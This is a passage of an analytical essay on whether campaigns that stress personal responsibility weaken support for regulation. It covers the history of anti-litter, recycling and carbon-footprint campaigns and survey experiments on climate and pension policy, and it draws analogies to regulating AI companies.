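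- People understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles, a victim and someone who meant to act. A witness to a police shooting sees the officer who fired, while institutional racism has no intentions and so doesn't fit the second role.
- Harm by an intentional agent provokes outrage, and outrage makes people want to punish. They can punish an officer or an employer, but it is unclear how anyone would punish capitalism.
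- People who want to punish someone look for reasons to hold that person fully responsible. They play down outside pressures, and may even express a stronger belief in free will.

These points explain why people prefer to blame individuals rather than diffuse systems, but AI companies fall somewhere in between. OpenAI has a name and a chief executive, and people can sue or boycott it, so it resembles an individual culprit much more than capitalism does. The urge to punish could help a campaign for corporate liability. But people could also direct that urge at one executive, whose resignation would satisfy them without changing the law.

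Shifting blame from companies to users seems to be the other strong way that an appeal to individuals could weaken demand for AI regulation, because errors usually involve a visible user and an invisible design decision. For example, a news report might describe a judge fining a lawyer for citing cases that a chatbot invented. The report has a culprit, a clear lapse and a punishment, so readers may conclude that lawyers should be more careful. A second report on the same fine could add how often the leading chatbots invent cases and what their makers knew about it before release. If shifting blame does weaken demand for regulation, readers of the first report should blame the company less than readers of the second, and those whose judgements change most should also lose the most support for regulating it. Both groups could still agree on how much harm remains.

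### Feeling entitled, or feeling pushed

Moral licensing means feeling entitled to do less because one has already done something good. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* describes two versions. With "moral credits", a person feels that her accumulated good deeds offset a lapse, which she still recognises as a lapse. With "moral credentials", the earlier good deed changes how she sees the later one, so it no longer looks wrong.

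Unlike someone who thinks her own efforts are enough, a person who feels licensed by a good deed can admit that most of the harm remains, but she feels less obliged to do anything about it. The deed should therefore have this effect even if it is unrelated to the problem. For example, giving blood might reduce support for a carbon tax. *If it weren’t for COVID-19…* looked for this kind of effect between measures against the pandemic and a climate policy. According to *Identity and Guilt as Mediators of Pro-environmental Spillover*, tests of whether personal action lowers policy support by relieving guilt have had mixed results.

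Moral licensing is probably a minor factor for AI. It works only if people feel they need an excuse for opposing a rule or not caring about it. Few people can feel guilty about having no opinion on the testing of AI models in the way that many feel guilty about flying. If licensing matters at all, it should affect acts that take effort, such as going to a protest, more than survey answers.

Reactance is psychologists' term for the resentment a person feels when a message seems to threaten their freedom. According to Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, the person becomes angry and looks for counterarguments, then tries to recover the freedom, perhaps by ignoring the message or doing the opposite. Some may vote against the party they associate with the message. *Is it Up to Me or Them?* (Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, 2023) found that people felt more threatened by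 appeals for individual change than by appeals for policy.

Resentment should reduce the personal behaviour as well as support for regulation, because resentful people reject both the advice and the politics that seem to go with it. People who think they have done enough, by contrast, have at least done something. In *Don’t Tell Me What to Do*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (2020) found that climate advice made people less willing to act themselves and less willing to support pro-climate candidates. Softer wording should help if the cause is resentment, but should do little if people think they have already done enough.

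Resentment can also have the opposite effect. Researchers at LMU Munich analysed comments on climate messages and found people masking their frustration by passing responsibility to a larger group. A user tired of hearing about her prompts might well reply that the companies should fix their own products. Rules can cause resentment as easily as advice can. In a survey of more than 3,000 Germans, even people who cared about climate change reacted badly to mandates on their way of life (reported in Mother Jones, 2026). For AI, a polite notice to double-check answers seems unlikely to anger anyone. Scolding people for using chatbots at all seems more likely to, as does a law that restricts users directly.

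### How personal action could raise support

Personal action can also lead people to support regulation. Someone who acts on a problem may come to see herself as a person who cares about it, and then support a policy because it fits that image. *On the Use of Nudges to Affect Spillovers in Environmental Behaviors* calls the environmental version of this self-image "environmental self-identity". In an example from *Compensatory and Catalyzing Beliefs*, one runner thinks "I ran an hour, let's keep up the good work", while another shows licensing by thinking "I ran an hour, I deserve a big slice of cake".

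If identity links personal acts to policy support, people's reasons for acting should matter more than how many acts they perform. Raimi argues that people are more likely to treat an act and a policy as complements when they look similar and serve the same larger goal. A student who checks a chatbot's answers to protect her grade learns nothing about herself as a citizen, while a volunteer who checks them because she worries about false medical advice has a concern that would also be a reason to support a law.

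Identity may be especially important to policy demand, which the model handles badly because it counts only consequences. Lewry and Lombrozo report that, in their earlier work, a sense of duty to vote predicted voting more consistently than people's belief that their vote contributed to the outcome. A message that made people feel personally responsible for AI could similarly lead some of them to attend a public hearing out of duty.

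People may also try to manage a problem themselves and find that they can't. A parent who discovers that her son has got round every control she set raises her estimate of R. This is the reverse of perceived sufficiency, so support for regulation should fall when an attempt succeeds and rise when it fails. Failure might also convince her that nothing works, including laws, in which case b falls and she gives up on both her own efforts and regulation.

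Kukowski, Bernecker and colleagues (2022), in *Climate policy support as a tool to control others' (but not own)*, tested whether people who have trouble controlling their own behaviour want policy to do it for them. In surveys of 610 and 270 people, they found no strong evidence that they do. Support for climate policy was higher among people who thought others were doing too little about climate change, even after the researchers allowed for environmental attitudes or social norms.

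One explanation is that people are willing to contribute to a common good as long as others do too. Someone who already makes the effort loses little if it becomes compulsory, so c is low for her, and the rule stops others from benefiting without contributing. Support should then rise mainly among people who act themselves, and mainly for rules that bind people like them. Kukowski and colleagues asked about regulating individual behaviour, so their finding is limited evidence about support for regulating AI companies. A student who writes her own essays may want her school to ban chatbots for the whole class without wanting any new rule for OpenAI.

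Finally, visible action can influence people who see it. If many people publicly cancel a subscription, onlookers may infer that the issue matters and that supporting a law on it is normal. Support for regulation should then rise even among onlookers who do nothing themselves, while private acts such as checking a chatbot's answer should have no such effect. But public cancellations could also lower support. Someone who sees a friend's QuitGPT post may decide that the public is ready for regulation, or that customers are already keeping OpenAI in line. Researchers could distinguish these reactions by asking onlookers how much of the problem they think is left.

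## Did campaigns about litter, recycling and carbon footprints delay regulation?

People who distrust appeals to personal responsibility often point to older campaigns in which companies asked the public to stop littering, recycle more or shrink their carbon footprints. Historians have good evidence that some of these companies wanted to avoid regulation, but much weaker evidence that the campaigns achieved this, because the same companies were also lobbying legislators, warning of job losses and outspending their opponents on ballot measures. The evidence of delay is strongest for recycling, but it worked largely by giving legislators another policy to choose.

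### Vermont's ban and the founding of Keep America Beautiful

In the late 1940s Americans returned 96% of soft-drink bottles to get back a deposit of a cent or two, and bottlers often reused a bottle 20 to 30 times. *Was Curbside Recycling the Invention of Beverage Companies* (Conversable Economist, 2012) takes these figures from the work of the historian Bartow Elmore. Brewers, and later soft-drink companies, then switched to throwaway containers, which let them ship from a few large plants instead of many local ones. Many of the empties ended up beside roads.

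State legislators objected to non-returnable bottles before any national anti-litter campaign existed. A Maine bill proposed a ban on selling malt liquor in them in January 1951 (Maine State Legislature, *An Act Prohibiting Sale of Malt Liquor in Non-Returnable Bottles*, 1951), and Vermont passed a ban in 1953. Farmers blamed discarded containers for damaging their equipment and injuring cows, according to Gardiner's *Inside Plastic Executives’ Late-20th-Century Campaign to Blame Consumers for Their Industry’s Waste*, an excerpt from her 2026 book *Plastic Inc.*

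Vermont's law banned the sale of beer and ale only in nonreturnable glass, according to its text in the Supreme Court of Vermont's *Anchor Hocking Glass Corp. v. Barber* (1954). Gardiner writes that the state prohibited disposable beer cans, but shops could still sell beer in cans, and the glass manufacturers who challenged the law complained that it kept them from competing with can makers. The court upheld the law that May, reasoning that legislators could ban one hazardous kind of litter without banning every kind.

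The distinction between glass and cans affects how to interpret the founding of Keep America Beautiful, the anti-litter organisation at the centre of this history. *Seeing Green* (Dunaway, 2015) names its founders as the American Can Company and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company. A law like Vermont's threatened the glass company's sales but gave the can company an advantage. American Can may well have feared that the next state would ban cans too, but Vermont's law had not yet harmed the company.

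The histories also disagree about when Keep America Beautiful was founded. Dunaway's book gives 1951, which would rule out Vermont's ban as the cause, but his later essay gives 1953, and Gardiner gives 1954. The organisation's own *Key Milestones in Our History* helps to reconcile the last two dates. It describes a meeting at a New York hotel on 15 October 1953 that set up a council on roadside litter, which became Keep America Beautiful within a year. Ginger Strand, in *Orion* magazine in 2008, dates the launch to October 1954, five months after the Vermont ruling, and treats it as a response to the law.

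Keep America Beautiful's account doesn't mention Vermont. It lists the Boy Scouts, garden clubs, motorists and state highway departments at the first meeting, alongside the packaging and beverage industries. The order of events is consistent with a defensive motive but doesn't prove one, since highway departments had their own reasons to want less litter. Still, the manufacturers were open about wanting to change the public's behaviour. Current Affairs' *How Corporations Convinced America that Litter is Our Fault* quotes a 1954 magazine notice that praised them for recognising "their responsibility to help correct the untidy habits of the American people".

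Vermont let its ban expire in 1957, which Gardiner, Strand and the University of Vermont's *Bottle Bills* (2024) all attribute to industry lobbying. Keep America Beautiful had broadcast its first national public service announcement only the year before, and it did not begin working with the Ad Council, the advertising industry's public service body, until 1960. Its advertising therefore had little time to change Vermonters' minds, and lobbying seems enough to explain why the ban expired.

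### From "litterbugs" to the "Crying Indian"

The campaigns of the 1960s used the slogan "Every litter bit hurts" and popularized the word "litterbug". The Ad Council acknowledged that disposable packaging was increasing, but it blamed litter mainly on "individual thoughtlessness". From 1964 the advertisements featured Susan Spotless, a girl who pointed at rubbish her parents had dropped. According to Strand, the planners agreed in 1967 to start calling litterers "slobs", and a year later they called them "pigs". She adds that the sponsors made sure their own bottles and cans never appeared as litter.

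By then environmentalists were blaming the companies. Around the first Earth Day, in April 1970, protesters delivered a pickup truckload of empties to Coca-Cola's headquarters in Atlanta. Soon afterwards the advertising agency Marsteller, which also worked for American Can, took on Keep America Beautiful's next campaign. According to records Dunaway found in the Ad Council's archives, its vice president said that Americans "considered everyone else but themselves as polluters", and that the campaign had to overcome this "mind-set" by showing that polluters were people, whether in industry or on a picnic.

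This remark is the best evidence of intent in the litter case, because the man in charge said he wanted to change whom the public blamed. He did not say this would defeat a particular bill, though Dunaway reads the remark as a sign that business leaders feared environmentalists would threaten their control over production.

Strand writes that in the late 1960s, Ad Council members from outside business, led by the president of Dartmouth College, threatened to end the Council's support for Keep America Beautiful unless it moved on from litter to pollution in general. The campaign therefore widened partly because of people who wanted it to be more environmentalist, although American Can's agency decided how it would treat the subject.

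The resulting advertisement first aired on Earth Day 1971. Iron Eyes Cody, an Italian American actor playing a Native American, paddles a canoe through polluted water and sheds a tear when a motorist throws rubbish at his feet. A narrator says, "People start pollution. People can stop it." Television stations showed it so often that they wore out their copies.

The "Crying Indian" advertisement was famous, but that doesn't show it had a political effect. Dunaway (2017), in *The “Crying Indian” Ad That Fooled the Environmental Movement*, argues that its influence persists in news coverage that puts personal choices ahead of politics. However, he doesn't compare coverage before and after the advertisement, and Iyengar's research on episodic news found that television news had its own tendency to focus on individuals.

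### The fights over bottle deposits

A deposit law, or "bottle bill", adds a deposit of a few cents to the price of a drink, and the customer gets the deposit back by returning the container. Drinks companies disliked these laws because they shifted the cost of handling empties from city governments to the companies.

Keep America Beautiful took the companies' side. Strand says it openly opposed a proposed Michigan ban on no-return bottles in 1962. *Keeping America Befuddled* (2006), a history by the Container Recycling Institute, which supports deposits, dates the decision to oppose bottle bills publicly to 1974, when the organisation's president testified against one in California. Environmental groups on its advisory committee threatened to leave, and it promised to stay neutral. But in July 1976 American Can's chairman, William May, told Keep America Beautiful's board that supporters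 of deposits were "Communists" and called for a full mobilisation against four state ballot measures. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left the board in August, and by October more than a dozen groups had cut ties. In November voters in Michigan and Maine approved deposit laws.

The closest thing to evidence of an effect is a memo by Thomas Williams of the EPA about the Clean Community System, a programme that helped towns organise against litter. He wrote that, once established, the programme "tends to abort any local efforts to institute beverage container deposit systems". Williams was writing at the time, and his agency still belonged to Keep America Beautiful, so his opinion deserves some weight. But it is one official's impression, and working out how many deposit laws the programme prevented would require knowing how many towns would have passed them without it.

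The programme also seems to have reduced litter. EBSCO's *Keep America Beautiful Is Founded* reports that Macon, Georgia, cut its measured litter by 80%. If a council lost interest in deposits after a result like that, it would be an example of perceived sufficiency, and the council might have been right that the campaign was enough to deal with litter. But deposits would also have saved energy and reduced the city's bill for collecting rubbish, which a clean-up campaign does not do.

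Elsewhere, ordinary lobbying was enough. In 1971 a student committee in Yonkers, New York, proposed a five-cent deposit, and the Democratic mayor and the leading Republican on the council both backed it. According to Gardiner, the president of a 7-Up bottling company then told the council that 500 jobs would go if his plants had to close, and representatives of Coca-Cola, Pepsi, the brewers and the grocers made similar predictions. Support collapsed, and the full council never voted on the bill. One councilman did say that companies were dealing with the waste problem themselves, but he was relying on voluntary action by business rather than on people to litter less.

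The companies could afford to repeat this elsewhere. *The Big Beverage Playbook for Avoiding Responsibility* (Pecci, Blair and Budris, 2022), a report for an environmental law group, quotes mid-1970s testimony by the brewer William Coors that the industry spent at least $20 million a year fighting deposit laws.

Washington state's 1970 vote on a deposit measure offers a rough test of whether anti-litter advertising weakened support for regulation. According to Gardiner, the measure had 80% support in polls a few weeks before the vote, then lost by 51% to 49% after the industry spent $2 million on advertisements against it. One account puts the supporters' spending at $6,000. Keep America Beautiful had already been blaming litterers for 16 years when those polls were taken, so its message doesn't explain the later fall in support. The industry's spending may not explain the whole fall either,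 because early polls often exaggerate support for ballot measures.

Oregon's legislature passed a nearly identical proposal, as Whatcom Watch's *Oregon's Bottle Bill* points out. Oregon History Project's *Tom McCall & the Bottle Ban* dates its passage to July 1971, less than three months after the "Crying Indian" ad first appeared. National anti-litter advertising reached both states, so it can't easily explain why only one got a deposit law. Oregon had a determined governor, and its legislators did not face a multimillion-dollar campaign like the one that had won over Washington's voters. The industry's lobbyists also alienated some Oregon legislators.

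The law quickly cut drinks containers' share of roadside litter, from 40% to 10.8% in 1973 and 6% in 1979, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Beverage Container Act (Bottle Bill)*. Gardiner reports that 91% of Oregonians approved of the law, that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted a national version, and that the Nixon administration backed one in 1974. Congress considered a national law at least five times in the 1970s but never passed one.

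With majorities that large, deposits did not fail for lack of public support. This counts against the claim that blaming litterers defeated deposits by persuading people not to want them. The advertising could still have weakened demand for the policy if people who told pollsters they favoured deposits felt too responsible for litter themselves to push for them, but nobody seems to have asked them about this.

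Congress also passed major laws on clean air in 1970, water pollution in 1972 and endangered species in 1973. It enacted the water law over President Nixon's veto, about 18 months after the "people start pollution" advertisement first aired nationally. The advertisement clearly did not convince Congress to let factories regulate themselves, though the laws might have been stricter without it.

### Recycling as a rival to deposits

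The argument that recycling delayed deposit laws is stronger. Elmore (2012), in *The American Beverage Industry and the Development of Curbside Recycling Programs, 1950–2000*, calls the promise of recycling "a powerful weapon" against these laws. In an interview for BackStory's *Cashing In*, he says beverage companies first told legislators that they would run recycling centres themselves. But the centres were expensive, and few people would return containers without being paid. The companies then promoted kerbside collection, which taxpayers would fund and which would supply the companies with cheap recycled material.

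The beverage companies found allies in waste haulers, scrap dealers and environmental groups, including the Sierra Club. The companies could now argue that deposit laws would harm recycling. Aluminium cans were the most valuable material in the recycling bin. *Curbside Recycling and the Beverage Industry*, which reproduces passages of Elmore's work, describes the industry's claim that losing the cans to a deposit scheme would remove most of the revenue from selling recyclables. This argument gave legislators who supported recycling a reason to vote against deposits.

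The timing fits this argument fairly well. Ten states had deposit laws by the mid-1980s, and most had adopted them after the "Crying Indian" aired. After 1986, as kerbside recycling spread, only Hawaii passed one. However, the states most willing to pass deposit laws may already have done so, and lobbying against such laws continued. Pecci and colleagues cite an estimate that opponents outspent supporters by as much as 30 to 1 between 1991 and 2011. In 2014 the American Beverage Association spent $5 million to defeat an expansion of deposits in Massachusetts, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *Bottle Bills and Curbside Collection*. The association also supported replacing the state's deposit law with kerbside collection, the substitution Elmore describes.

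But kerbside recycling is a poor example of personal responsibility displacing institutional action. Although households sort the rubbish, governments pay to collect it, so legislators were choosing between two public policies, one of which suited the industry. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a legislature funding AI-literacy classes instead of passing a law that requires companies to test their models. A notice telling users to check a chatbot's answers is less similar because it doesn't give legislators an alternative policy to vote for.

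Recycling could also have made people more interested in waste policy. The MIT Press Reader's *Recycling Is Not Garbage* argues that recycling's greatest potential is to make waste and its consequences visible. Someone who fills a bin with plastic every week might start to wonder why there is so much of it, though the history of deposit laws can't show whether many people did.

### What plastics companies knew

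Companies promoted plastic recycling even though some of their own people thought it would fail. A 2020 investigation by the broadcaster NPR and the documentary series *Frontline* cited a 1974 speech in which an industry insider expressed "serious doubt" that recycling plastic could ever be economically viable. Larry Thomas, a former head of the plastics industry's main trade association, told the reporters that if the public thought recycling was working, it would worry less about the environment. *The Fraud of Plastic Recycling*, a 2024 report by the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports lawsuits against oil companies, quotes an Exxon Chemical executive who in 1994 expressed commitment to the "activities" of recycling but not to its "results".

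Thomas's remark is more useful than most because he was describing perceived sufficiency as a business strategy. He believed the strategy would work, but his belief is not evidence of what the public thought. The early doubts were also mostly about cost, which depends on policy. According to Pecci and colleagues, Americans recycle 62% of plastic drinks bottles that carry a deposit and 13% of those that don't. States with deposits may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that plastic bottles go unrecycled partly because the drinks industry kept deposits out of most states.

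California's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in September 2024, accusing the company of misleading the public about plastics recycling for decades. ExxonMobil blamed the state's own recycling system and later sued the attorney general for defamation. Winters (2026), in *Plastic pollution is putting an old legal doctrine to a new test*, reported in November that lawsuits were testing the central question in such cases, which is still open: whether companies are liable under public nuisance law for pollution that occurs after they sell a product. Companies and their allies also fight newer laws directly. In June 2026, 17 states and a trade group sued to block a California law meant to reduce plastic packaging waste (Associated Press, *17 states and trade group sue California over plastics packaging law*, 2026).

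Lawsuits are a good source of evidence about intent because they can force companies to hand over documents. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes papers about the company's internal deliberations that became public through a separate case in Massachusetts. Lawsuits are a less promising source of evidence about delay, because a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers has to prove the deception but usually doesn't have to prove that legislators would otherwise have passed a law.

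### Oil companies and the carbon footprint

The carbon footprint grew out of the "ecological footprint", which William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed at the University of British Columbia in the early 1990s. The ecological footprint is an estimate of how much land and water a population needs to supply its resources and absorb its waste. Rees first applied it to cities, to show how far their demands reached beyond their borders. In the mid-2000s BP put a carbon-footprint calculator on its website and ran advertisements asking people about their own footprints. This helped turn a measure that researchers had used for whole populations into one that people applied to their own driving and holidays.

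In *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an excerpt from their book *It's on You* (2026), Chater and Loewenstein say that BP marketed the carbon footprint "cynically" while fighting "any and all measures" to curb emissions from fossil fuels. The second claim is too strong, because in 2007 BP joined other companies and environmental groups in calling for a mandatory American limit on greenhouse gases. It left that coalition in 2010, and in 2018 it spent about $13 million to help defeat a proposed carbon fee in Washington state. BP seems to have supported climate policy in general while opposing some specific policies. That is compatible with wanting to shift responsibility to consumers, but it is weaker evidence of a single plan than opposition to every measure would be.

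In a more systematic study, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, compared 180 of the company's documents on climate change, including internal papers, peer-reviewed articles and "advertorials" (paid opinion pieces) in the *New York Times*. They used software to find words and topics that were unusually common in one kind of document, then studied how the advertorials presented the issue. In public the company emphasised climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy. Supran and Oreskes conclude that this language made climate change seem less serious and put the responsibility on individuals, much as tobacco companies had blamed smokers.

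Comparing a company's public and private language is a good way to detect a deliberate choice of emphasis, because it shows that the company had other ways of describing the problem. But it doesn't show whether the advertorials changed readers' minds, because Supran and Oreskes would have found the same words either way.

*It's on You* builds a general history from these cases. Chater and Loewenstein treat the "Crying Indian" as the template for a strategy that they also find in debates about guns, obesity, pensions and opioids. They add that behavioural economists, themselves included, helped by promoting i-frame remedies. This second claim is more original, and it is more credible because it goes partly against their own interest. But adding industries mainly adds evidence of motive. Even if companies in eight industries blamed their customers while lobbying against regulation, we still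 couldn't tell whether the blame or the lobbying delayed it.

### What a test would need

To show that a campaign delayed a law, a researcher would have to estimate when the law would have passed without the campaign. Dunaway, Elmore and Gardiner argue from archives and the order of events instead. Such an estimate is very difficult for national television advertising like the "Crying Indian", because there is no comparable population that wasn't exposed to it. The effect of the Clean Community System may be easier to estimate, because towns joined at different times and some never joined.

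A simple comparison of those towns could still mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many towns were considering deposit laws:

| What happened in the town | Share that passed a deposit law |
|---|---|
| No clean-up programme and no lobbying | 20% |
| Clean-up programme only | 18% |
| Lobbying only | 8% |
| Both | 7% |

Lobbying alone accounts for 12 of the 13 percentage points of the fall between the first and last rows, but someone who compared only those two rows might credit the programme. The historical cases mostly resemble the last row, since the companies that paid for the advertising usually sent lobbyists too. The middle rows would separate the two causes, but a researcher would need town-by-town records of lobbying to fill them in.

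Towns also chose whether to join. Those with the worst litter may have been the most eager for both clean-ups and deposits, which would hide any harm the programme did. If towns that already preferred voluntary measures were more likely to join, the programme would look more harmful than it was. A researcher could reduce this problem by comparing towns whose councils were considering similar proposals when one of them joined, and by measuring how many years each town took to pass a law as well as whether it passed one.

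Even a good study of towns would not show what residents thought. Researchers have surveyed people before and after plastic-bag charges were introduced, but it is too late to ask the residents of Macon in 1976 whether cleaner streets had made them care less about deposits.

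## Which experiments found that attention to personal action lowers support for policy?

Several research teams have run experiments on climate change and found that support for policy fell when people thought about what individuals could do, or when they could also choose a painless measure. In one series of experiments, support fell by about 8 to 19 percentage points, but that series tested a government nudge. Only a few of the other experiments tested anything like a request to behave responsibly.

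### A checklist in Japan

After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan suspended most of its reactors, which had generated more than a quarter of its electricity. To avoid blackouts, a campaign called *setsuden* ("saving electricity") encouraged people to save power by, for example, using fans instead of air conditioning and unplugging appliances. About four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. Half read about setsuden and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, the rest either read the description without a checklist or read nothing about the campaign. Everyone then said whether they would support a tax increase on carbon emissions.

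Werfel tested a reminder and did not ask anyone to save more energy. Some of the comparison group had also read about the campaign, so merely hearing about a national effort is less likely to have caused the difference.

Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* reports that people who filled in the checklist were "about 13 percent less likely" to support the tax. If half of the comparison group backed the tax, this could mean that support fell to 43.5% (a relative fall of 13%) or to 37% (a fall of 13 percentage points). The relative reading seems more likely, partly because "less likely" usually describes a proportion. It also better fits a commentary by Raimi, published alongside the study and quoted in climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*, which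 calls the effects "small" but possibly "enough to sway the outcome of a close election". A fall of 13 points would also sway many elections that weren't close.

The fall in support did not depend on political ideology. It was largest among people who had taken the most actions and those who rated energy and the environment as more important. The larger fall in the second group is the most worrying part of the result for carbon tax campaigners, who would normally count on people who care about the environment. Werfel warned against applying the result to people who spend their lives advocating for environmental policy, and people who rate the environment as important in a survey may be far from being activists.

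Werfel also sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, so he could compare their answers before and after. Those who ticked the most boxes became more opposed to government action than the others. Following the same people is better than comparing different people, but the number of boxes ticked wasn't randomly assigned. People who had done a lot during setsuden may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how their opinions changed.

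In further surveys, a checklist with only one very easy action, such as having recycled at least one item in the past week, had no statistically significant effect on support for the tax. But people were 15% less likely to support it if they ticked a box saying they thought recycling was important. These results are slightly odd if people oppose the tax because they think they have already done enough, since agreeing that recycling is important saves no energy, while recycling a bottle saves at least a little. Werfel also tested whether making people feel morally good about themselves increased their opposition to government action, but the results were inconclusive.

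The null result for one easy action may be relevant to AI, because double-checking a chatbot's answer seems closer to recycling one item than to spending a Japanese summer without air conditioning. If the same pattern held for AI, reminding people of a small precaution might barely lower their support for policy, while reminding them of months of careful supervision might lower it more. This is a guess based on one study about electricity.

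Earlier research had shown that government spending can reduce private giving. In his doctoral dissertation, *Private contributions and public opinion*, Werfel (2018) used several experiments to look for the reverse effect. He concluded that private contributions may reduce support for government spending "at least under certain conditions". The effect seemed especially likely when a message presented the contributions as progress towards a goal rather than a commitment to it.

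### A green-energy default and a carbon tax

In 2019, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein reported six experiments on whether a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax. They recruited most participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Participants read about a tax of $40 per ton of carbon and about a rule that would enrol households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. They then imagined they were policymakers and decided what to implement.

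In the first three experiments (1A, 1B and 2), some participants could choose only between the tax and nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the last three (3A, 3B and 4), the researchers mainly varied whether people decided on the tax before or after the nudge. The table counts everyone who chose the tax, including those who also chose the nudge.

| Experiment | People compared | Tax alone, or first | Nudge also available, or first | Fall in points | p-value |
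|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% | 15 | 0.025 |
| 1B, milder description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% | 8 | 0.069 |
| 1B, tax described as costly | 399 | 46% | 38% | 8 | 0.114 |
| 2, green-energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | 19 | below 0.001 |
| 2, pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | None | 0.910 |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% | 18 | below 0.001 |
| 3B, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | 17 | 0.001 |
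| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% | 9 | 0.064 |

The falls were calculated from the unrounded figures. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the nudge made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

By that standard, three of the seven comparisons involving the green-energy nudge were not significant, though their results were in the same direction as the others. With around 200 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the true fall is about 13 or 14 points, so it would often miss a fall of eight points. The researchers did find a significant fall when they analysed both halves of Experiment 1B together.

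They also pooled all seven comparisons and estimated an average effect of d = 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). Here d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. When about half of people support a policy, a d of 0.30 amounts to roughly 15 percentage points, which is a substantial effect for a survey experiment. The effect varied between experiments by more than chance would readily explain, so 15 points is an average over somewhat different situations.

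Experiment 2 is the most informative of the six because it rules out a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once as the explanation. A nudge enrolling workers in pension plans did not affect support for the tax. People seem to have treated green electricity as a partial replacement for the tax because it addressed the same problem. The order of the questions doesn't explain the results either. In Experiment 3A, about 86% of participants supported the green-energy nudge whether they considered it before the tax, after it or at the same time.

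The effect appeared with pensions as well as climate change. In Experiment 3A, support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, fell from 59% to 41% after people considered a nudge that enrolled workers in private retirement plans. In both cases, however, people were considering a painless policy alongside one that would cost them money.

For Experiment 3B, the researchers contacted 4,455 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, and 641 completed the survey. More than half said their current or past work involved public policy. Support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points among the alumni, and support for expanding Social Security fell from 64% to 54%, though the second fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Both falls were significant among those with policy experience. The alumni also rated the green-energy nudge as slightly more effective than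 the carbon tax, a surprising mistake for people with their training. This experiment comes closest to testing Chater and Loewenstein's worry that nudges distract officials, but the alumni were answering a hypothetical question at home, without colleagues or lobbyists to tell them how little the nudge would achieve.

Experiment 4 tested whether better information would keep the nudge from lowering support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first, but learned that it would have very little impact on emissions, and 72% of them supported the tax. In a fourth group, which learned that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes, 73% supported the tax. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

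The information clearly raised support for the tax and may have cancelled the crowding out, but part of the rise might have had nothing to do with the nudge. The experiment had no group that received the same information without considering the nudge first. Telling people that a carbon tax could lower their other taxes would probably make it more popular in any circumstances. Telling them that household electricity causes only a small share of emissions could also be an argument for a broader policy.

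In Experiment 1B, explaining that the tax would substantially raise the price of transport, heating and other goods cut support from 72% to 46%, about three times the effect of offering the nudge. Similarly, warnings about jobs and costs seem to have hurt bottle deposit proposals more than anti-litter advertising did. The nudge reduced support by about eight points whether or not people were told about these price increases, which does not fit well with the theory that people cling to an easy remedy to avoid a painful one.

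None of the six experiments included an appeal to virtue. In Experiments 1A, 1B and 2, everybody read about the nudge before deciding, and the groups differed only in whether they could choose it, so drawing attention to the nudge can't explain those results. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggested that a campaign teaching people to cut their own emissions might have a similar effect, but did not test one.

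Support for a policy may fall even when personal responsibility isn't involved. Raimi describes a similar worry about geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting cooling particles into the atmosphere. Learning about geoengineering can lower people's support for cutting emissions, and telling them that it can't solve climate change alone reduces or removes the effect. Individuals aren't expected to carry out geoengineering themselves, but like the green-energy default, it seems to offer a way around a costly policy.

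### Reading about individual or systemic policies

*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao, Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) looked more directly at attention. It uses the term "attentional opportunity cost" for the attention that individual behaviour takes away from changes to the system.

The April 2023 version of the paper reports two experiments with 1,800 people, covering climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants read about policies that target individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about systemic policies, such as taxes and mandates. In the first experiment, people who had read about individual measures were more likely to propose such measures themselves and to hold individuals, rather than organisations, responsible for solving the problem. In the second, they were more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals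 than to one that seeks systemic reform.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments by the same team, presumably from a fuller version of the paper. It also reports that people who had read about individual measures rated systemic ones as less effective.

Asking people for their own proposals avoided reminding them of taxes, but part of the result may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just read several descriptions of awareness campaigns may assume that the researchers want another one. The donation result is harder to explain this way, but participants had to choose between an organisation of each kind, and some might have supported both if they could.

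A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group. Everyone had read about either individual or systemic policies. As in the imaginary experiment on an AI testing law, the systemic message could have caused the whole gap by making people more interested in taxes.

The experiments are therefore more useful to a campaign group choosing between two leaflets than to anyone judging a company's safety notice. Ghasemi and colleagues built on this work with research in Iran and Australia, and found no loss of support for systemic policies.

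### Appeals to save energy and change habits

In two experiments, participants read that individuals' conduct matters or that they should change it, which is closer to the personal-responsibility messages that critics object to.

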